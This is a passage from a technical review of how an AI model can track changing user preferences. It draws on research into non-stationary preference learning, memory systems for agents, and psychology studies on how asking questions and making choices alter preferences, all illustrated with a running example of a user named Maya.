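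Storing preference states works best when old preferences return. Suppose the assistant has stored one state in which Maya stops on 90% of evenings and another in which she stops on 30%, and it assumes a 2% chance of a switch each evening. If it starts out sure that she is in the 90% state, three evenings in a row when she doesn't stop raise the probability of the 30% state to about 89%. It can then use what it learned the last time she was in that state, such as what she cooks instead. But if her new rate is 60%, neither state is right, and the assistant will keep switching between them.

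### Forgetting in chatbot training

Developers train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, which may span several years. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, measures an answer's reward by how much more probable the answer is under the model being trained than under a reference copy from before training. It therefore does not need a separate reward model.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add gradual forgetting to this method. Their non-stationary version minimises the loss

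L(θ) = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

h = τ log [π_θ(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] − τ log [π_θ(a′ | x) / π_ref(a′ | x)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. In each, someone at time t preferred answer a to answer a′ for prompt x. The policy π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the reference copy, and τ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. The function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) is the Boltzmann rule for two options. The only new part is the factor γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present, which gives older comparisons less weight. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary one.

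Son and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, which here means the expected reward that the trained model loses compared with the best policy for present preferences. If γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), then with high probability

regret = Õ(d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4))

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of parameters that describe the preferences, and B is the greatest total distance those parameters can move over the period. Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The formula for γ makes forgetting faster when preferences move more. Four times as much movement doubles the limit. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

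The guarantee is weak for preferences that never settle. If they drift at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to n, so the limit rises instead of falling as data accumulate. The proof also assumes a simplified kind of model, a steady supply of comparisons over time, and a trainer who knows B. In practice, γ may not need to be exact. In one simulation with gradual drift, the formula gives a γ of about 0.94, and Son and colleagues found final accuracy was stable for values from 0.5 to 0.9.

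They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on data with artificial drift. In one test, an automatic judge labelled the earlier comparisons and a different judge labelled the later ones. When the judges disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, the new method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. In another test, opinions on world issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The new method predicted the final opinions with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped. With no drift, the two methods did equally well. But for some of the tests, the researchers set γ using the known date of the change, which a real trainer would have to estimate.

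### When comparisons are enough

The regret limit covers a model that learns once from a fixed set of data. An assistant that learns as it goes can also choose which comparisons to ask for. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) studies a learner that repeatedly picks two of K options and observes a noisy preference between them. Only significant shifts are counted. Roughly, a new one occurs when no option has remained a good choice throughout the time since the last one. The paper asks whether a learner that doesn't know the number of significant shifts, L, can keep its total regret over T rounds to about √(KLT). If it can, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as long as significant shifts become rare relative to the number of rounds.

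Whether an algorithm can achieve the target depends on how regular the preferences are. Suppose Maya picks noodles over curry 60% of the time, and curry over a sandwich 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity means she picks noodles over a sandwich at least 60% of the time. The stochastic triangle inequality limits her margin over an even split to the sum of the other two margins, which are 10 points each, so she picks noodles at most 70% of the time. Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can achieve the target if preferences satisfy only strong transitivity, or if the learner knows only that one option beats every other. An algorithm can achieve it when both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality hold.

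The Boltzmann rule, the usual model of choice, satisfies both conditions, so the favourable result covers it. Under this rule, Maya would choose noodles over a sandwich 69% of the time. But if she compares noodles and curry by taste, and noodles and sandwiches by price, her choices may violate either condition, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

### Forgetting only what has failed

A forgetting rule that applies to everything discards a lot of good evidence. If Maya tires of noodles, she probably still wants to eat before eight and still dislikes coriander. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that becomes less certain only where its predictions have failed. The system picks one of several chatbot answers for a user and receives a rating for that answer alone.

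The system describes each answer by a list of features, g, and its uncertainty about the answer is √(gᵀA⁻¹g). The matrix A accumulates evidence, so uncertainty is small for answers that resemble many earlier ones. In standard methods, each observation can only reduce it. If the user's preferences then change, the system remains confident in exactly the area where it is now wrong, and stops trying alternatives there. PEARL adds a step that can reverse this:

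A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η(r − r̂)² × ggᵀ

Here r is the actual rating, r̂ is the predicted one, and η sets the size of the step. The step raises uncertainty about answers that share features with the one that went wrong, and has little effect on the rest. The system takes this step only when the error is larger than the recent average for that user, and uncertainty cannot rise above its starting level. The system also explores more for users whose ratings it has been predicting badly. If Maya gave two noodle suggestions low ratings, the system would try other food but keep suggesting dinner before eight.

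Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that no fixed rate of exploration gives low regret both when preferences are stable and when they shift. Under their adaptive rule, total regret grows with the number of users whose preferences changed instead of the number of users overall.

The researchers tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, and introduced the drift in preferences themselves. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than a system that never explored and always picked the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than systems with sliding windows or gradual forgetting. With stable preferences, it did about as well as the system that never explored. Models that stopped learning before the drift scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for choosing at random.

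PEARL does not diagnose why a prediction failed. The extra step occurs in about 40% of interactions, so many of its triggers are probably due to chance. A false trigger does little harm because the step changes only the system's uncertainty about the user's preferences, not its estimate of them. The step is therefore a safer response to a bad evening than recording a new preference.

### Switching between stored preferences

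Some changes in behaviour are regular alternations between goals. A thirsty mouse in a maze looks for water, drinks, explores for a while and goes home. An observer who forgot the mouse's interest in water each time it drank would have to relearn that interest an hour later.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal has a small set of reward functions and switches between them with fixed probabilities. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which reward function was active at each step and re-estimating each function from the steps assigned to it. For mice in a maze with 127 junctions and dead ends, it predicted behaviour better than a rival method in which rewards drift smoothly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that intentions change in discrete jumps. Switching may not explain all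 of the advantage, because their algorithm also did better in a simulated grid when both methods were limited to one reward function.

Fixed switching probabilities leave out the effect of experience. Maya is more likely to want something else after four bowls of noodles in a week than after one. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the fixed probabilities with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what has happened. The probability of intention k at step i is then

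P(k) ∝ f_k(history) × π_k(action | situation)

The network supplies f_k, the weight on intention k given the history. The other factor is the probability of the action if the agent were following the reward function for k.

The researchers first simulated an agent that becomes more likely to abandon its goal each time it hits a barrier, and the network learned to track this rising likelihood. They then used the mouse records, which cover ten thirsty mice over seven hours in the dark, with water available at most once every 90 seconds. The model found three intentions, which the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. It gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. In recordings of people steering robot arms, it separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling without labels.

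In the maze, the network's input at each step included the mouse's current move, so the score may overstate how well the network would predict a move it has not seen. The researchers also chose the number of intentions, and the method needs the complete record of behaviour before it starts. An assistant could use the method to review Maya's year and find that she skips noodles at the end of each month, when money is short. The assistant would need a different version to recognise her intention tonight before she leaves work.

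### Why an agent needs evidence after it acts

All these methods need some sign that an old prediction has failed. Many assistants ask questions only when they are unsure, so they won't ask when they are confident in an outdated model. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves how serious this problem can be.

Suppose the assistant orders Maya's dinner on each of 100 evenings. She wants noodles until some evening and curry from then on, and the change is equally likely to happen on any of the 100 evenings. Nothing else she asks for changes, and the assistant gets no feedback on its orders, so they cannot depend on when the change happened. On evening t, her preference has already changed with probability t/100, so ordering noodles is wrong with that probability and ordering curry is wrong with probability (100 − t)/100. The assistant does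 best by ordering noodles for the first half and curry for the second, which gives an expected 25 wrong dinners. Over T evenings, the expected number is about T/4, so a single undetected change can cause losses that grow in proportion to the number of evenings.

Now suppose Maya corrects each wrong order by naming the dish she wanted, and the assistant updates its model at once. It then makes at most one mistake per change, so at most K mistakes over K changes, however many evenings go by.

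The proof that losses must grow applies to agents that learn nothing after the change. It assumes the agent is never unsure and so never asks a question. The result would not apply to an assistant that gave Maya a short test every few weeks regardless of its confidence, even if it got no feedback on its orders. So the agent needs some evidence from after the change, and corrections are one source.

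The guarantee of one mistake per change assumes that people are consistent and their corrections are accurate. If Maya stops for noodles on 90% of evenings at random, an assistant that always predicts a stop is wrong 10% of the time. One that updates fully after each error, and so predicts whatever she did last, is wrong 18% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. A correction such as "I've gone off noodles" justifies a quick update, but a single skipped evening doesn't.

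They also tested the idea on simulated users, 40 of whom gave instructions to a household robot and 20 of whom shopped online. The agents first learned each user's preferences, then had a chance to adapt after the preferences changed. The table shows the agents' success rates in a final test without feedback.

| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
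| Accepts corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Once it had written confident notes about a user, it stopped asking and kept acting on those notes. It did much better in shopping, perhaps because the choices there were hard enough to keep it unsure. Questions also prevented mistakes at the start, when the agent knew nothing about the user.

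### How current assistants do

Assistants based on language models usually track preferences by storing text, either conversations or notes about them. They can make basic errors. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user sets a favourite music genre to folk, changes it to classical, and later sets a meal style. When the user asks for the current music genre, the model replies "pescatarian".

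Inferring a change that the user never stated is harder. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on *HorizonBench*, the test built around life events, and ten did worse than guessing. This is probably partly because the benchmark kept only questions that five language models had all answered wrongly without the conversation history. Every model was less accurate when it relied on a search for relevant passages than when it read the whole history. A search for Maya's favourite dinner would find her praise of noodles but miss the conversation about her new job across town, which never mentions food.

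In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. They based four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, and removed identifying details. Each user had 99 sessions with the assistant over four months, during which five of the user's preferences changed. The researchers combined four language models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, with four memory systems. The table gives averages over the language models.

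| Memory | Right both before and after a change | Right both at work and in personal life, where the preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| MemOS | 10.8% | 19.9% |
| Mem0 | 14.2% | 22.2% |
| Search of raw messages | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Notes in a file that the assistant always reads | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| Told the current preference | 98.3% | 99.5% |

Guessing at random both before and after a change would succeed roughly a fifth of the time, so most of these systems did worse than guessing. An assistant that uses the same default each time can't be right both before and after a change. The last row shows that the models could nearly always select the right behaviour when told the preference.

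The three systems that search their memory often stored the evidence but failed to find it. With these systems, a usable preference reached the assistant in only 7 of the 334 cases the researchers checked, compared with 60 of 111 for the file of notes. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. The searches returned the reminder or other past events but not the objection, and the assistant chose to send reminders freely. With the file of notes, the assistant made a different error, applying a preference from work to personal life or the reverse. Assistants also kept old habits after making the correct selection. One chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day" with three reasons.

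### Better records of change

Search fails partly because it looks for text that resembles the request, and an outdated preference resembles the request as closely as a current one. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, instead score each past message by its Bayes factor, which measures how much the message raises the probability of the right answer:

score = log P(answer | request, message) − log P(answer | request)

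An assistant does not know the right answer in advance, so the method uses a model trained on solved examples to recognise messages that would score highly. With one language model, the method averaged 84.9% over four memory tests, against 65.6% for the best alternative. With another, it averaged 82.1%, against 71.7%. The training examples came from the same four tests, which probably explains part of the lead.

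The notes can also carry more information. In *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), each note contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and its status. A claim can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. On questions about users with changing preferences, two language models with these notes answered 53.7% and 48.4% correctly, about 5 percentage points better than with any other compact memory tested. Both models did better still when given the full history.

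The labels for evidence, situation and status account for only a small part of the improvement. When Lu and colleagues trained the same system to write plain notes, accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.9 points. In a separate test of ordering food and booking travel, the assistant completed more tasks correctly on all four attempts with the plain notes, but it did so on at most 17% of tasks with either kind of note.

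A memory that holds only the latest version of each preference cannot restore an earlier one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this failure "state collapse" in *EvoArena*. They instead log every change to the memory, recording the old entry, the new entry, the reason and the evidence. If Maya gives up noodles while she is saving for a holiday, the log would let the assistant suggest them again when she gets back. In tests where software, computer tasks or users' preferences changed in stages, existing agents averaged 39.6%, and the log added 1.5 points. It added 3.7 points to the share of sequences in which the agent got every stage right.

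## How asking and choosing change preferences

When the assistant can't tell from how Maya spends her evenings whether she still likes noodles, it can ask her. Her answer is evidence, but the question may also affect her. If she has never thought about it, she may form an opinion to answer. If she already likes noodles a little, saying so may make her like them more. The question may just remind her of the shop, so that she stops there that evening without any change in her tastes. Or it may have no effect, and the assistant may mistake ordinary variation in her answers for one.

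A new or stronger preference belongs in the model, since Maya now has it. After a reminder, the assistant should keep its estimate of her tastes and give less weight to evidence from the next evening or two. If only her answers varied, the assistant has nothing to correct, and it would lose evidence for no reason if it stopped asking for fear of influencing her.

### Opinions formed on the spot

People often answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review sixty years of research on these answers, which researchers call "non-attitudes". The review begins with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. People give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and give far fewer when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

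Preference construction is a less extreme case. The person does care about things that bear on the question, but combines them into a preference only when someone asks. The result depends on what comes to mind at that moment. People may choose one option but rate another higher, and they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. If the assistant asks Maya about noodles on a cold evening, she may think of hot broth and say she loves them. If it asks after a salty lunch, she may say she has had enough. Both answers are sincere, but they don't reliably predict what she will say next week.

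A constructed answer can also last. Maya may remember telling the assistant that she loves noodles and from then on think of herself as someone who does. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to measure preferences before and after a person commits to something. In most of their experiments, that commitment has been a choice.

### Choosing, then rating again

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm published the first free-choice experiment. Participants rated a set of household goods, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's fell. Psychologists call this "spreading of alternatives", and for half a century they took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation was that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when they give up something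 attractive, and relieve it by deciding that they never much wanted it. Self-perception theory instead explains the result by proposing that people infer their own preferences from their choices, much as they would infer a stranger's.

Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose two songs are truly worth 5.5 and 4.5 to Maya. Her ratings are slightly noisy, and the first time she gives both songs a 5. She then chooses the better song. When she rates them again, accurately, the chosen song rises by 0.5 and the rejected one falls by 0.5. The experiment records a spread of 1, although she likes each song as much as before. The researchers learned from her choice which song she had underrated and which she had overrated.

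This happens even if Maya chooses imperfectly. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she picks the better song 73% of the time. The spread is 1 when she picks the better song and −1 when she picks the other, so the average is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Chen and Risen prove that the average spread is positive whenever ratings are unbiased but imperfect and choices depend at least partly on preferences.

Some experiments included a control group that rated the items twice without choosing between them. This did not solve the problem, because researchers often excluded the roughly 25% of choosers who picked the item they had rated lower. The control group still contained people who would have done the same, so the groups differed before anyone chose.

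Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with preferences that never changed. Close choices still produced clear spreading, and easy ones produced almost none. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern because an easy choice involves giving up little, but the statistical artefact also produces it, because an easy choice adds little to what the first ratings have already shown.

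An assistant could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it estimates that Maya likes two dinners equally, watches her choose one and then asks her to rate both. She will tend to rate the one she chose higher. The assistant might conclude that its offers are shaping her tastes when it has only learned more about them.

### What survives the objection

Chen and Risen's remedy is to have some participants choose only after rating everything twice. Any spreading between their two ratings must be an artefact, because they have not yet chosen. Chen and Risen found spreading in this group. In their first study, people who chose after the first rating but before the second did not show significantly more of it. In a second study, which made the choice more important, the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

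Later studies suggest that a real effect remains. Researchers usually report its size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An earlier review of uncorrected experiments found a d of 0.61. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that corrected for the artefact and got 0.26. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and got 0.40, with no sign that unpublished null results explained it. That figure depends on how well each study removed the artefact. Izuma and Murayama point out that one proposed method, which compares chosen or rejected items with other items instead of with each other, does not fully remove it.

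Another method is to make the choice uninformative. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, told participants that two faces would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred by intuition. The flash actually showed two copies of an unrelated face. After each choice, the computer displayed two faces that the participant had earlier rated equally and put a coloured frame around the supposedly chosen one. Preferences could not have guided these choices, yet participants later rated the "chosen" faces higher than before. Their ratings of the other faces did not change.

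Ratings of the chosen faces rose significantly only when people were told to choose the face they preferred, and not when they were told to choose the one they did not prefer or the rounder one. Attention alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though the first two experiments had only 20 people each and could have missed smaller changes. In another experiment, ratings of the chosen faces still rose after the researchers revealed that the choices were random. This is hard for self-perception theory to explain, since people who know that a choice was random have no reason to infer a preference from it.

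Choices about money seem to be different. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) controlled people's choices without deceiving them. They first offered each person a target lottery and an alternative, randomly assigned to be obviously worse or obviously better, for example with a top prize 20 pence lower or higher. This determined whether people chose or rejected the target. People then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Over eight such choices, the 298 people who had chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for the 288 who had rejected them.

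The study was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.2, so it is good evidence that merely having chosen a lottery does not make people choose it again. It is weaker evidence about Maya's dinners. Someone who turns down a lottery because it pays 20 pence less knows exactly why, so she has no dissonance to relieve and no hidden taste to infer. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment on how much people liked things, in which participants were specifically asked to compare the items. It also found no effect.

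Some of the change may come from people better estimating a preference they already have. In a snack food experiment reported in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023), some participants chose by rating both snacks in a pair at once on sliding scales. The ratings had already moved apart by the time people submitted them, and they moved partly back together in a final round of ratings. Wider gaps went with faster, more confident and more consistent choices. Lee and Holyoak conclude that moving the ratings apart helps people decide, which fits the idea that people start with a vague sense of each snack's value and refine it when a choice is close. Since the sliders also registered the choice, some people may have exaggerated the gap to make their answer clear, which would help explain why the gap later shrank.

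If Maya refines her view of noodles and curry by comparing them, the assistant should rely on her later ratings, because they are more accurate. If she talks herself into liking whatever she picked, the later ratings are still accurate, but they describe a preference that the assistant's offer helped to create. In both cases her ratings move apart after a close choice, so the assistant can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

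### Asking about future behaviour

Questions can also change what people do. In one experiment, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of this "question–behaviour effect" and found an average effect size of d = 0.24.

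*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 trials that randomly assigned people to answer questions or not, with about 104,000 participants in total. This review found a much smaller average effect, 0.06. If half of a group would normally do something, an effect of 0.24 would raise that share to about 61%, and an effect of 0.06 would raise it to about 53%.

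Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.29 for health behaviour alone, so the difference in subject matter does not explain the gap. In a commentary on their review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), who also worked on the 2020 review, identify several other causes. Wood and colleagues included non-randomised studies and did not formally assess each study's risk of bias. They also classified behaviour differently, for example by counting blood donation as prosocial rather than health behaviour. When Rodrigues and colleagues applied a similar classification to the trials in their earlier review, the effect on health behaviour rose from 0.09 to 0.14, so classification explains only part of the gap.

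Leaving results unpublished can also inflate the estimated effect. A researcher running a large trial can easily add a small test of whether the questionnaire changed behaviour, then leave it out of the report if it finds nothing. When Wood and colleagues corrected for missing studies, their estimate fell from 0.24 to 0.15. In the 2020 review, the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance had an average effect of −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 for the other 37. Those six trials deserve more weight because registration prevents researchers from choosing their outcome after seeing the results. But they covered only a few kinds of behaviour, such as drinking, cancer screening and organ donation, and their results varied considerably.

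Wood and colleagues also found a larger average effect in laboratories (0.38) than elsewhere (0.17), and for students (0.31) than for other people (0.12). In a laboratory, people often act soon after answering, with the experimenter nearby, and may feel they should do as they said. Questions that asked people to predict their behaviour had an effect of 0.29, while questions about intentions had an effect of 0.12, which was not significantly different from zero. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so changing "Will you stop for noodles this week?" to "Do you intend to?" might not reduce the assistant's influence on Maya.

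Neither review shows that questions change what people want. A question about exercise might make someone value exercise more, or might just bring it to mind. Wood and colleagues tested several explanations, including dissonance and easier recall of existing attitudes, and found little support for any. They found that the effect shrank as time passed between question and behaviour. The effect of a reminder would fade in this way, but a new preference could fade too. If Maya stops for noodles on the evening after a question, the assistant should treat that visit as weaker evidence of her tastes than an unprompted one.

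### False feedback about a choice

An assistant may also tell people something false about their own preferences. For example, its notes might list curry as Maya's preference when she chose noodles. Psychologists have studied a similar situation by secretly swapping what people chose for something else. Many people fail to notice the swap, which psychologists call "choice blindness".

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, showed 32 people in Singapore 20 pairs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. For ten pairs, participants only made a choice. For five others, they saw their chosen face again and typed why they preferred it. For the remaining five, the computer showed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it and asked for the same explanation. Participants noticed the swap at the time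 on only 16.9% of these trials.

They then rated every face separately, and 25 of them did so again about two weeks later. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had really chosen, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

| What they did after choosing | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
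| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

False feedback nearly halved the gap on the first day but did not reverse it. Chen and Risen's objection does not undermine this comparison, because the researchers decided in advance which trials to swap, regardless of people's preferences. Two weeks later, the three conditions did not differ significantly. With 25 people, the study could have missed a small lasting effect, but it provides no evidence that one false statement changes tastes for long.

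The accurate feedback also had an effect. On the first day, the gap was larger when people had explained their real choice than when they had only chosen. Those who explained had seen the face again and also given reasons for liking it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. So if an assistant asks Maya why she likes noodles just before asking how much she likes them, she may give a higher answer than if it had asked only how much. The assistant should also ask for her view before showing her its own estimate. Otherwise she may accept a mistaken estimate, and the assistant will treat her agreement as confirmation.

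### Whether annotators' answers are preferences

Developers train chatbots on judgements from paid or volunteer annotators, who rate or compare answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether these judgements express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They searched two public datasets for cases in which the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once.

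An analysis of PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content offered nothing to have a preference about, and 14 as constructed preferences, because there were several reasonable ways to judge it. Four looked like careless or confused answers, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most annotation is meaningless. The classification also rests on the researchers' reading of the content, without separate evidence of what the annotators thought.

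In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of reworded versions of the same request. The ratings differed by 15 points or less in about 71% of comparisons, and by more than 30 in about 17%. One annotator gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

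Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. More consistent annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. However, someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale's upper limit could explain some of this relationship. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but not that the consistent annotators are right.

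Models of noisily rational choice already allow for inconsistency. If someone rates a greeting at random, a model that estimates noise separately for each item will correctly learn almost nothing from those ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. Their stronger objection is that errors can follow a pattern. If annotators react to technical wording instead of danger, a reward model trained on more of their data will still learn to do the same, and a larger noise term will not prevent this.

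Consistency checks can also miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a test that repeats the same questions, but averaging their answers would combine measurements of two different things. To detect this, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the question or compare patterns of answers across groups.

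### Teaching people how to answer

If people interpret a question differently, researchers can try to get them all to interpret it the way the learning method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths.

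The learning method has to assume what makes one path preferable to another. The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns, the total reward collected along each path. An alternative is that they compare regret, which is how far each path falls short of the best decisions:

regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

Here V\*(s_t) is the most reward the vehicle could expect from its situation at step t, and Q\*(s_t, a_t) is the most it could expect if it takes action a_t there.

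Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal. One path takes it 4 moves away from the goal and collects 2 coins, for a partial return of −2. The other takes it 4 moves straight towards the goal, for a partial return of −4. If people compare partial returns and follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, 88% of them will prefer the path with the coins. But that path leaves the vehicle 14 moves from the goal, so the vehicle can finish with at most 34 points, compared with 40 for the direct path. The coin path therefore has a regret of 6, and people who compare regret will almost always prefer the direct path. A learner that wrongly assumes these people compare partial returns will infer that they dislike coins.

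Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of moving people's answers towards one model or the other, each time comparing them with a control group.

| Change | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
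| Trained them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved answers towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to move them towards regret, but the shift was too small to be significant. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to promote a third model, based on the change in expected total reward, but this moved answers significantly towards regret. With nine or ten people per group, the size of these effects is uncertain, but the last result shows that rewording a question can change people's answers in a way the designer didn't predict.

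Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express preferences but not the underlying reward function. That claim is reasonable in this game, because the researchers had taught everyone the point values and could check whether a learner recovered them. In most of the experiments, the altered answers produced reward functions that led to good driving more often than the control group's answers did. The clearest exception was training people to use partial return and testing them in the same game, which made the learned reward functions worse.

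These methods can improve measurement when people already have a preference and the question is ambiguous. If the assistant asks Maya "Which dinner would you enjoy more tonight?" instead of "Which is better?", she knows whether to consider her health, and the assistant knows how to interpret her answer. The two questions measure different things, so the assistant must not treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still have been a bad decision, so a learner needs to ask about the outcome and the decision separately.

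Their evidence does not cover people who form a preference while answering. If developers train annotators to judge a chatbot's advice by its immediate outcome, some annotators may come to care more about immediate outcomes, and researchers would have no taught point values to compare with the result. Training also weakens the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, because an annotator with no opinion can still apply a rule consistently. A better check would be whether the learned model predicts what people choose later, in ordinary circumstances and without the training. If it predicts these choices better than a model learned from untrained answers, the training probably made existing preferences easier to measure. To rule out a lasting change in the preferences themselves, researchers would also need to compare the later choices of trained and untrained people.

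### How a tracker can measure its own disturbance

A service with many users can apply the method of the health trials. It asks a randomly chosen group whether they still like noodles, then compares how often they and the other users visit noodle shops, which it can observe without asking anyone. The comparison should include everyone who was asked, even those who ignored the question. People who answer questions about noodles may already be keener on noodles, so counting only them would repeat the mistake of the old free-choice experiments.

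The service needs about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 at the 5% significance level, and about 4,400 in each group for an effect of 0.06. The assistant could instead experiment on Maya alone by asking her on randomly chosen evenings, but detecting an effect of 0.06 would take about 24 years, even if no question affected the following evenings. The assistant will therefore have to rely on an average from other people, although Maya may be more or less suggestible than they are.

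A third group can help separate a reminder from a change of preference. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest comparing questionnaires with simple prompts. The service could send some users a message that mentions the noodle shop without asking anything. If 53% of both the message group and the question group visit that week, compared with 50% of users who got neither, the question probably worked as a reminder. If the question raises visits to 56% and the difference is still there a month later, a change in what people want becomes more likely.

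To measure how asking changes what people say, the service can ask a random half of its users in March and all of them in April. If the two halves' April answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is an effect of the March question. This works only if the March question does not change who answers in April, so the service should also compare the two halves' response rates.

Varying the order of questions shows whether one answer affects another. Suppose the assistant asks 1,000 users whether they would like curry this week before it mentions noodles, and 60% say yes. It asks another 1,000 about noodles first, and 52% say yes to curry. The gap of 8 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so the noodle question almost certainly lowered the share who said yes to curry. That question didn't affect the 60%, but the figure may still include people who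 formed an opinion only because the assistant asked about curry.

The same approach works for choices. The assistant can ask some users to choose after the first rating and others after the second, then calculate the spread the same way for everyone. In the example of the two songs, the artefact alone produces an average spread of 0.46 in either group. If the spread is 0.60 among those who chose after the first rating, choosing accounts for the extra 0.14. The other group should choose soon after the second rating. Izuma and Murayama criticise a study in which the same people made one set of choices on the first day and the comparison set three years later, because the noise in their choices may have changed in that time, which would change the size of the artefact.

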